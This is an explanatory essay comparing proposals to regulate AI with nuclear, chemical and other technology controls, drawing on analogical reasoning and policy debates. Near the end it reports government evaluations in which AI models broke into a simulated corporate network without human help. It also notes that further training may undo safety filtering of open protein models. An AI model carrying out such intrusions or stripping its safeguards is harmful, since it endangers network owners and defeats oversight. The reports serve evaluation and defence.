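# Comparing AI regulation with the regulation of nuclear technology and physics research

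## How nuclear technology and AI are made, and why people compare them

Nuclear technology draws energy from the nuclei of atoms. States use it to generate electricity and to build the most destructive weapons in existence, and since the 1940s they have controlled it through licences, secrecy rules, inspections and treaties. Artificial intelligence (AI), the technology behind chatbots and software that writes code or steers robots, has spread much faster and under looser rules. Company heads, officials and scholars disagree on whether governments should regulate AI as they regulated nuclear technology. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that try to draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Much of the debate depends on how each technology is made, because a government that wants to control something has to know what its makers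 need and who supplies it.

### From uranium ore to fuel or a weapon

Natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb or in most power stations, because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the variety whose nucleus splits readily when a neutron hits it. Each split releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the process sustains itself and is called a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction.

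A mill near the mine extracts the uranium from the ore as a powder. A chemical plant turns the powder into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, for enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Enrichment plants usually use centrifuges, cylinders that spin so fast that the slightly heavier molecules with uranium-238 drift towards the wall and leave the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Bomb designers want around 90 per cent, which operators can reach with the same kind of centrifuge by repeatedly feeding the product back in. To make reactor fuel, a factory presses the low-enriched uranium into pellets and seals them in metal rods. In the reactor, the rods heat water to make steam, which drives a turbine to generate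 electricity.

The reactor also provides another route to a weapon. While it runs, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also sustain a chain reaction. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Some reactor types burn natural uranium, so a state can produce plutonium without enriching uranium. The United States used highly enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. These two are still the fissile materials of practical importance, meaning those that can sustain the chain reaction a nuclear weapon needs, and nobody can build a weapon without one or the other. Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that these materials also give off measurable signatures, so inspectors can find even tiny traces.

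### From chip design to a model in use

Making an AI model starts with chips. Companies such as Nvidia design processors that do many simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic inside AI models. Most of these companies have no factories of their own, so they send their designs to a foundry, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Specialised plants then join the processors to fast memory. AI developers and cloud companies buy the finished chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands and install them in data centres, where a dense network lets them work as one machine. The industry calls the resulting computing power "compute".

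Training consumes most of a developer's compute before a model has a single customer. The model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which begin as random values. A program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next piece, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. It does this over trillions of pieces of text, or tokens. Further rounds reward the model for solving problems or for answering as its developer wishes. Developers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and for the text-prediction stage they use a rule of thumb:

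FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in roughly 17 days. At two bytes per weight, the trained model would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

That file is the product. A developer can keep it on its own servers and charge customers for answers to requests sent over the internet, or it can publish the file. A model whose file is published is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it.

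Nuclear technology and AI both depend on finite physical inputs that few parties can supply. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) treats this as the one similarity that helps anyone who wants to control them. Few states have ever been able to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on an industrial scale. According to the paper, the United States and China held more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the compute needed to build AI models in 2024. The comparison works well up to the end of training but poorly after it, because every additional warhead needs its own fissile material, whereas an additional copy of a model needs only storage and chips to run it on. The builders also differ, since states made the first reactors and bombs, while in 2023 firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two (Klyman and Piliero, 2024).

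### The treaty, the agency and the national regulators

Three kinds of institution do most of the work that people have in mind when they praise or criticise nuclear regulation.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and get access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. The five nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament.

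The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is older than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Eisenhower proposed the agency to the United Nations in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and it began work in 1957. Its job is to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that they serve no military purpose. Its inspectors use accounting, seals, cameras and visits, together called safeguards, to check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

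The IAEA also publishes safety standards, but national regulators license power stations. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a company may build and operate a reactor, inspects the plant while it runs, and can order it to shut down.

The record of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons partly explains why people compare AI with nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would become nuclear powers within a decade. Nine have nuclear weapons today, according to a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* that the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian. The essay warns against giving the Non-Proliferation Treaty all the credit, because American pressure or the cost dissuaded several governments.

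### Who has made the comparison

People compared AI to nuclear technology well before ChatGPT. In 2019, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates described them as rare technologies "that are both promising and dangerous" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*).

The comparison became a matter of policy in May 2023. That month Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, asked the US Congress for a new agency that would license the development of large models, Quartz reported. A week later, *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said that projects to build AI that would outdo people at most intellectual work would probably need "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency). Under the proposal, quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body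 Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, an international authority could inspect systems above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could also require audits, test the systems against safety standards and restrict their deployment. The three men thought a ban unrealistic, arguing that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

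The best-known version of the comparison appeared on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The statement compares the size of two dangers and proposes no institution, although readers soon associated it with the call for an IAEA for AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea of such an agency within weeks. Afina and Lewis responded the same month that the nuclear model would not work for AI.

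In Washington the analogy also served the opposite purpose. People who invoke the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, usually want AI to advance faster. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) traces this usage to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission's 2024 report recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Other proposals draw on peacetime physics research and use CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as a model for shared AI research.

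By 2026 the comparison was commonplace, and its best-known users meant quite different things by it.

Altman still uses the IAEA as a model, but the body he proposes has changed. In February he told an international summit in New Delhi that the world may need "something like the IAEA" to coordinate on AI, and that such a body would have to respond quickly to new circumstances, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that he and other company heads proposed a standards forum to the G7's leaders in June. His *Financial Times* article two weeks later, summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026), described "a US-led international forum" that would set standards, assess risks and make the technology available to nations and companies that follow the rules. He named the IAEA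 as a model alongside aviation safety rules and international financial standards. This proposal puts less emphasis on inspection than his 2023 one and is closer to the bargain in the NPT, which rewards compliance with access.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares AI to nuclear weapons more readily when discussing relations between states than when discussing domestic regulation. He has likened American plans to sell advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (The Irish Times, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared domestic AI regulation to that of cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed or operated. He wants independent testing before release and a government power to block dangerous models. He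 wrote that the strongest systems may later come to look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials" and would then need harsher measures, but he advised against imposing them before then. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, at least in Minval's version, claims that he describes today's most powerful models in those terms, which his own text does not support. He is far less cautious about relations between states, where he considers AI "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so" and urges democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries.

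Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, makes the strongest statement. Klyman and Piliero quote him as seeing a "significantly higher risk" in AI than in nuclear weapons, and the *Foreign Affairs* essay attributes a similar remark to him. Neither quotation addresses what a government should do about the danger.

The bluntest official comparison came from John Ratcliffe (2026), director of the Central Intelligence Agency, who said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that it "would not be misplaced" to call the capabilities of the most advanced models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Less than three weeks earlier, the US government had placed an export control on two Anthropic models, requiring a licence to supply them to foreign countries or persons, which forced the company to withdraw them. The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*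 therefore described the speech as a tacit defence of that policy. The prepared text does not connect the comparison to the export control. Ratcliffe used the phrase while explaining why his agency had to adopt AI quickly and accept some risk.

### Four meanings of "nuclear regulation"

Someone who asks for AI to be regulated like nuclear technology may mean any of four practices, and can want one without the others.

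The most tangible kind of control is control of materials. Governments and inspectors track fissile material, and suppliers refuse to provide it, or the equipment for making it, to those they distrust. This depends on a chokepoint, an input that a dangerous activity requires and that a few parties can monitor or withhold. Amodei's policy on chips applies the same reasoning to AI.

Efforts to keep nuclear knowledge secret began before the bomb was built. Leó Szilárd, a physicist who foresaw nuclear weapons in the 1930s, urged his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret, with limited success according to the accounts that Hatz reviews. After the Second World War, American law classified data on nuclear weapons and on the production of fissile material. Similar proposals for AI would protect model weights and training methods from theft or publication.

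Agreements between states limit what governments themselves may build or pass on. They include the NPT and the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, and they often depend on inspectors to verify compliance. Altman's proposed IAEA for superintelligence falls into this category, although its inspectors would examine the work of private companies.

Before starting up a reactor, its operator has to satisfy a regulator that it can run that particular plant without endangering the people nearby. This licensing has little to do with bombs. Altman's 2023 proposal to Congress followed the same pattern, as does the testing regime that Amodei would model on aviation. Hatz found that scholars had only recently taken up the comparison with licensing and were fairly optimistic about this approach, since it adapts procedures already used for aircraft, medicines, finance and nuclear power.

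## What an argument from the nuclear case has to show

People who want chip controls, secrecy rules, treaties or licences for AI often argue that because a measure worked for nuclear technology, and AI resembles nuclear technology, the measure should work for AI too. Philosophers call this an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes such arguments as starting from known similarities between two things and concluding that a further feature of one also belongs to the other. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and nobody has found a formal rule for telling good analogical arguments from bad ones.

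Counting the similarities between two cases does little to show how strong an analogy is. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes give some reason to think that Mars has, or once had, simple life. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But the added similarity is the cold, which makes life less likely, so the analogy supports life on Mars today less strongly than it supports life there in the past.

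The same problem affects the usual argument for comparing AI with nuclear technology. Hatz found that scholars typically cite four similarities. Both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, could transform society, matter to military strategy and are dual-use (they have civilian and military uses). None of these similarities explains why any nuclear control succeeded. Dual use even made control harder, because the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel and bomb material.

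The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in 1966. She laid out an analogy as a table with one column for the familiar case and one for the new case. The rows show which features the two cases share, and the columns show how the features within each case cause one another. Hesse accepted an analogy only if the shared features helped to cause, in the familiar case, the feature being inferred in the new one, and if nobody had shown that the new case lacked anything essential. Physicists once modelled heat on a flowing fluid, but Hesse considered this analogy unacceptable because they later discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, does not keep its quantity as it moves.

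The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that her test has a weak point, because a feature can be essential to one conclusion and irrelevant to another. Paul Bartha's 2010 version deals with this by requiring whoever makes the argument to state first how the shared features are connected with the result in the familiar case. A critic then looks for a "critical disanalogy", a feature that the connection depends on and that the new case lacks.

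British judges have long reasoned like this. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable after a customer fell ill from ginger beer with a dead snail in the bottle, because the manufacturer could have foreseen such harm and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court applied the ruling to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But when a defective crane injured a workman, judges refused to apply it, because he could examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift is much more like a crane than a bottle of ginger beer, but the judges based their decisions on whether the injured person had a chance to inspect it.

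### Why it matters that chips are not radioactive

Fissile material is radioactive and computer chips are not. In work on controlling compute that Hatz reviews, Sastry and colleagues count this among the limits of comparing chips with uranium, because it makes chips harder to detect. How much the difference matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the comparison.

Suppose an official proposes a treaty limiting AI chips and cites nuclear inspections as proof that such treaties can work. Nuclear inspections work partly because radioactive traces reveal hidden material, and a government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. Chips leave no such traces, so the official has to name another way of finding hidden ones, such as sales records or a large data centre's electricity use. If that method is good enough, this difference from the nuclear case does not weaken the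 argument.

Now suppose the official only wants to stop chipmakers from selling to a hostile country. The plan depends on how few companies can make the chips. Chips don't give off radiation as nuclear material does, but that difference doesn't affect this plan.

### Five premises

Advocates of nuclear-style controls on AI hope to prevent most actors from using it in the most dangerous ways. To argue for such controls from the nuclear record, they must explain why nuclear controls worked, to the extent that they did, and show that the same reasons apply to AI. The full argument has five premises.

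1. **Outsiders can tell the dangerous use from ordinary use.** The share of uranium-235 in a sample, for example, tells an inspector something about its purpose.
2. **The dangerous use needs a scarce input that someone can watch.** For nuclear weapons this is fissile material.
3. **Nobody can freely copy the finished product.** Warheads meet this condition, since each needs its own fissile material.
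4. **Governments can withhold the necessary knowledge, or do not need to.** They do not need to if a person who knows how to build the weapon still cannot get the material.
5. **Rivals can check one another and have reason to agree.** Without checks each side will suspect the other of cheating, and without a shared interest neither will sign.

Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that nuclear technology has no hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where the line was, and that diplomats, lawyers and engineers had to negotiate it. Critics of the comparison often claim that nuclear technology has a hard line and AI has none. Negotiators might be able to agree on a line for AI too, although they would need something measurable to base it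 on. Röhrlich also found that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available. An AI treaty could therefore be technically sound and still fail because governments lack a shared interest in it.

The nuclear record mostly supports the second half of the premise, that governments could manage without complete secrecy. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, observes that nuclear secrets could not be made secret again once they had leaked, and that a determined state could rediscover what it failed to steal. Efforts against proliferation therefore concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, which inspectors could monitor.

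The premises also depend on one another. Governments could tolerate the theft of a bomb design because the thief still had to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them, so the scarcity of chips gives less protection than the scarcity of fissile material did, and protection depends more on keeping the weights secret.

If a premise of the nuclear comparison fails, some proposals are weakened more than others. Supplier controls are pointless without a scarce input, and a treaty between rivals needs some way of checking compliance. Licensing depends much less on scarcity or on detecting hidden activity, because a company that wants to sell electricity to the public can hardly hide its reactor from the regulator.

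### How scholars have used the nuclear precedent

Many scholars who study nuclear institutions as models for AI advise against copying any one of them. Hatz found the 43 works in her sample by searching two citation databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles and reports, then following up their references. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded those that only mentioned the comparison or made no recommendations. These rules favour writers who found something to learn, so nobody can tell from her sample how many looked at the nuclear record and found nothing useful.

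Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address. One group covers the early development of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control. It focuses on how a shock can briefly make governments consider proposals they would normally dismiss.

A second group of writers deals with security and strategy. They tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI has so many uses besides weapons. Stafford and colleagues combined a model of nuclear rivalry with one of competition for patents, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

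Another problem area is international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is often used as a model and verification is the main concern. The remaining works draw on domestic safety regulation for lessons about subjects such as liability and accident reporting.

Hatz's main finding is that much of this work does not depend on AI being very similar to nuclear technology. Some authors borrow concepts. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower would attack if both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states refrain from seeking dominance through AI because rivals could attack the infrastructure this would require. Other authors look for warnings, for instance in the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Still others cite such plans to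 show that serious people once considered far bolder measures than governments discuss today. Differences between the two technologies can also be useful, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

This is a fair defence of using the comparison as a source of ideas, but a weaker defence of acting on those ideas. A policy based on the comparison still depends on a specific similarity between AI and nuclear technology. Deterrence by threatened attacks on data centres, for example, works only if each state can find and damage the other's projects.

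### The danger of a loose comparison

A comparison can also influence decisions before anyone has checked it. While considering whether to send a large force to Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself, "To give in = another Munich", referring to the 1938 meeting at which Britain's prime minister accepted Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia. Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not Munich. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) uses the episode to explain how a historical analogy shapes a decision. The analogy defines the problem, indicates what is at stake, makes one course look morally right and suggests how likely that course is to succeed. It also draws attention to what past and present have in common, which makes the differences easy to miss.

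Politicians might decide first and look for a precedent afterwards. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, drew on declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to argue that American leaders used analogies to think through their Vietnam decisions as well as to defend them. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, considers justification the more common use since the attacks of 11 September 2001. He notes that supporters of the Iraq war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, while opponents compared the war to Vietnam. Such appeals seem to work, since they raised Americans' confidence in their leaders' foreign-policy decisions in the experiments reported in *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action*.

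All this evidence comes from war and diplomacy, and officials who regulate a technology may have more time to check their comparisons. Still, calls for an IAEA or a Manhattan Project for AI seem to follow the same pattern, and neither precedent shows by itself that the policy would work. The same objection applies to one benefit Hatz describes, that an old plan for international control can make a similar plan for AI seem respectable. This would influence policy without providing any evidence that the new plan would succeed. She replies that policymakers already use the comparison, so scholars do more good by examining it than by ignoring it. Khong would rather have leaders assess the facts of a crisis directly and treat any mention of Munich as a warning sign.

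### Learning from one history

Even a careful argument from the nuclear case relies on a single history. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early plans for international control of the atom, acknowledge this problem, and Ord, another of the scholars in Hatz's review, adds that we can't directly observe what would have happened otherwise. For instance, several things slowed the spread of nuclear weapons at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the NPT contributed. The lesson of Munich has the same problem, since nobody knows whether a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler in 1938.

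Historians can partly get round this by studying individual countries that built the bomb, gave it up or never tried. But these countries are not independent cases, because they dealt with the same great powers and, after 1970, with the same treaty. More cases would not guarantee better policy either. Kramer and Muttreja (2022), in *International relations*, summarise Harold James's research on the financial crises of 1931, 1997 and 2008, in which each effort to avoid past mistakes opened the way to the next crisis.

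Vermeer widened the comparison to other technologies. He chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people had already proposed parts of their governance as models for AI. His assessment of them looks like this:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
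| Dual-use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Some entries hold only for a particular period. The internet's "No" reflects its early years, when its designers worried about privacy and information security but saw no obvious threat to human safety. The genetic engineering column describes biotechnology policy in the 1970s, and Vermeer warns that both the technology and the threats have changed since.

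He then considers what kind of AI would fit each precedent. If AI could cause broad harm, takes great resources to develop and depends on physical goods that governments can monitor, he thinks something like an IAEA might help. If the risks are minimal, he prefers the internet's model, in which public money funded early research and private bodies set standards by consensus. For the hardest case, AI that is dangerous but cheap to make, Vermeer recommends looking to genetic engineering as a precedent and warns against repeating the American export controls on encryption, which failed to keep the software from determined users.

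Genetic engineering owed its early success to agreement among a fairly small group of researchers. In the 1970s they voluntarily halted certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume under specific restrictions. Consensus on editing human embryos was harder to reach, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in breach of his country's regulations. Vermeer doubts that a pause in AI research could succeed without agreement on the risks. An open letter called for a pause in 2023, but even many of its signatories ignored the call.

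In 2024 Vermeer thought that accounts of catastrophe from AI were still too vague to produce the kind of agreement that nuclear weapons had. The US government has since considered two models dangerous enough to require an export licence, which strengthens the case for his nuclear scenario. But a single model can fit more than one of his precedents. Nuclear controls are a plausible guide while a company is training the model on tens of thousands of chips, because the training is expensive and the equipment is visible. Once the company publishes the weights, a government that wants to restrict the model faces much the same problem as the officials who tried to contain encryption software.

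## Weapons, dual-use goods and general-purpose technologies

Critics of the nuclear comparison often object that AI is not a weapon but a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine. If they are right, outsiders may find it hard to tell its dangerous uses from its ordinary ones. The objection is partly about words, but how governments classify AI also affects what kind of law they consider.

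A weapon is an object made to injure or destroy. States license the manufacture and sale of weapons and reserve the most powerful kinds for their own forces. Companies can usually buy dual-use goods, such as high-precision machine tools, freely in their own country, but exporters need a licence for the types that would help a foreign army most.

A general-purpose technology is much broader than any single good. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in the 1990s for the handful of technologies that drive growth across a whole economy in a given period. Such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps getting better and cheaper, and makes research more productive in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more once engineers put a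 small motor on each machine, because they could then arrange the building around the work. No government licenses every use of electricity. Separate laws cover wiring, power grids and appliances, and the law against murder covers deliberate electrocution.

Electricity, the chemical industry, nuclear fission and AI compare roughly as follows:

| | Where people use it | Improvement | Inventions that followed | Distance from a weapon |
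|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Nearly everywhere | Steady for over a century | Telephones, computers | Long |
| Chemical industry | Farming and most manufacturing | Steady | Plastics, synthetic drugs | Short, since some ordinary products explode or poison |
| Nuclear fission | Power stations, medicine, warships | Slow in recent decades | Medical isotopes, nuclear submarines | Short, since the same plants can make bomb material |
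| AI | Many sectors, and spreading | Very fast | Predicted protein structures, automated programming | Varies with the ability in question |

Fission looked more like a general-purpose technology in the 1950s than it does now. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power now supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers, and the bomb is still the main application of fission in relations between states. The founders of the international nuclear order were as unsure of nuclear energy's prospects as policymakers now are of AI's, according to Röhrlich, so early classifications of a technology deserve some caution.

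AI has spread commercially much faster. According to Derek Thompson's *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (2026), Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to more than $20 billion between December 2025 and March 2026. But a technology can meet all the economists' criteria for a general-purpose technology and still be dangerous. The chemical industry, for example, supplies both farmers and armies, sometimes with the same substance.

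### Fertiliser and explosives

Air is mostly nitrogen, but crops cannot use it until it has combined with other elements, a step called nitrogen fixation. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure. Carl Bosch turned the method into an industrial process for the chemical company BASF, which opened its first plant in 1913:

N₂ + 3 H₂ → 2 NH₃

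The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia, and factories turn some of it into nitric acid, which is used to make TNT and most other military explosives. Nitric acid reacts with more ammonia to form ammonium nitrate, which farmers use as fertiliser and miners mix with fuel oil for blasting. During the First World War, the British blockade cut Germany off from Chile, its main source of nitrate, and new ammonia plants kept its shell factories running. Today roughly half of humanity eats food grown with fertiliser made by the same process.

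Governments wanted the Haber-Bosch process, so they regulated products made with it rather than the process itself. France bought the rights from BASF in 1919 and later built its own plant in Toulouse. States license people who make or store explosives, and they limit how merchants and ports may store ammonium nitrate, which can explode. A neglected stockpile in Beirut did so in 2020, killing more than 200 people. Since 2021 the European Union has barred members of the public from buying ammonium nitrate in concentrated form. Farmers can still buy it, and sellers must report suspicious purchases.

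Controls on fertiliser work because a bomb-maker has to buy a bulky product and then do something unusual with it. The men who blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, killing 168 people, needed about two tonnes of it. But the system is patchy. The US Congress ordered a register of buyers and sellers in 2007, and more than a decade later the responsible department still had no final rule.

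The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. The treaty lists the chemicals of most concern, and inspectors visit plants that make them. Chlorine is too widely used in industry to be listed, but using it as a weapon still violates the treaty. The convention is therefore a working example of law based on use, with extra controls on a few production steps close to a weapon.

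### Thompson, Patel and the private bomb-maker

In 2026 a dispute over a military contract made the classification of AI a practical matter. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "any lawful use" of its models, but the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with every military contractor.

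Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that a clash of this kind was unavoidable. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, disputed his reasoning later in March in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*.

Thompson starts from the premise that international law binds only those who can be coerced. He argues that nuclear weapons put a state largely beyond coercion, which is why the United States could bomb Iran but not North Korea. Patel does not dispute this, and even accepts that no government would let the only company able to build nuclear weapons veto their use.

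Thompson and Patel disagree about whether AI is comparable to nuclear weapons. Thompson takes Amodei's remark about selling nuclear weapons to North Korea literally and asks what would follow. He grants that current models do not rival the American military and bases his argument on where the technology is heading. Patel's expectations are equally high. He thinks AIs will make up 99 per cent of the workforce, including soldiers, within 20 years. But he writes that a bomb "does one thing", whereas AI is closer to industrialisation. He argues that Thompson's logic would have let governments during the industrial revolution requisition any factory and ruin any manufacturer who refused their terms.

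Thompson also assumes that a company becomes a rival centre of power if it controls such a capability and decides what others may do with it. Patel answers that this is true only of a monopolist. The Pentagon could turn to half a dozen competitors, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in the same week.

Thompson concludes from his premises that Anthropic must leave final decisions to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. He presents this mainly as a forecast of how a powerful state behaves, and says he does not want Anthropic destroyed. The investor Erik Torenberg (2026) turns the forecast into a moral challenge in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*. He imagines a private firm in 1945 that offers President Truman atomic bombs with a switch that disarms them over cities. Torenberg admits the right response is not obvious, but asks the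 government's critics to justify anyone else holding that power.

Patel wants the law to ban specific destructive acts, such as cyberattacks, that would be unacceptable if a human committed them. He also wants to restrict how the government may use AI, especially for surveillance. He fears that a regulator with a mandate as vague as "catastrophic risk" could punish a model for criticising the president's tariffs. He would change his mind if a single developer had an insurmountable lead, and he agrees that in that case the developer should not be a private company.

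The industrial comparison supports Patel less than he suggests. He lists nuclear weapons among the products of industrialisation and says that societies dealt with such products through bans and rules on particular uses. With nuclear weapons, governments went much further and took control of the fissile material, because waiting for someone to misuse a bomb would have been too dangerous. So even if AI is treated like industry, some part of it may need nuclear-style control.

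One difficulty with Thompson's forecast is that even in wartime an American government does not always get its way with an industry it considers vital. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him return them. Thompson also argues in the same article that open models make the world safer because the best defence against AI is more AI. Hardly anyone would support spreading nuclear weapons for the same reason, so he seems to regard AI as less like a nuclear weapon than his main argument requires.

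### Removing the dangerous part

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took a position between the two when Derek Thompson asked him why a private company should build something its own chief likens to nuclear weapons. Clark compared AI to a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and said society has to decide which products may leave it. As an example, he cited Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's warheads. They tested the company's models for knowledge of nuclear weapons so that Anthropic could keep that knowledge from its customers. Clark expects biology to be harder, because abilities too risky for general release could also speed up medical research, and somebody will have to decide who gets them.

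The approach suits nuclear weapons design, which few customers have a legitimate need for. It is also technically possible in parts of biology. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. It reported in October 2026 that the filtering was effective and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but that further training might undo it. Someone who downloads such a model may therefore be able to restore the abilities that the filtering removed.

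Clark's factory also differs from an ammonia plant in a way that complicates regulation. A tonne of ammonia goes either to a farm or to an explosives works, and the sale leaves a record. A model's abilities are not produced separately, so an accountant and a criminal can use the same weights, and one person's use leaves no less for the other.

### What a first bomb changes

AI Frontiers notes that nuclear weapons and AI differ in strategic value. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. The American and Israeli strikes on Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025 showed that governments will use force to prevent a first bomb. AI is more like the combustion engine, whose military value depends on how good it is and how widely an army uses it. A state that obtains a mediocre model gains something, but its neighbours have little reason for alarm.

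Non-proliferation has a fairly clear test of success, because a country either has the bomb or does not. AI progresses gradually, so withholding it can only preserve a lead, and AI Frontiers argues that the important question is how a government uses the time it gains. Gradual progress also weakens Ben Thompson's forecast, since there may be no single day when a company turns from a contractor into a threat.

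Nuclear strength is also partly a matter of degree, and AI could also bring sudden changes. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads because numbers, missile ranges and the ability to survive an attack mattered. The commentary says superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. Smaller jumps are possible too, as when an attacker's skill improves gradually until they can break into a hospital network that had kept them out.

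### Civilian and dangerous ability in one model

Patel proposes laws against particular uses, but authorities usually enforce such laws only after someone has broken them. That may be too late if an ordinary commercial model can already do serious damage. The evidence for this worry is strongest in computer security. Defenders and attackers search for the same weaknesses, whether to repair or exploit them, and both rely on skills that programmers use every day.

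AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is the simulated network of a fictional research company, with stronger defences than AISI's earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, AISI had reported that a model could take over a small, weakly defended network.

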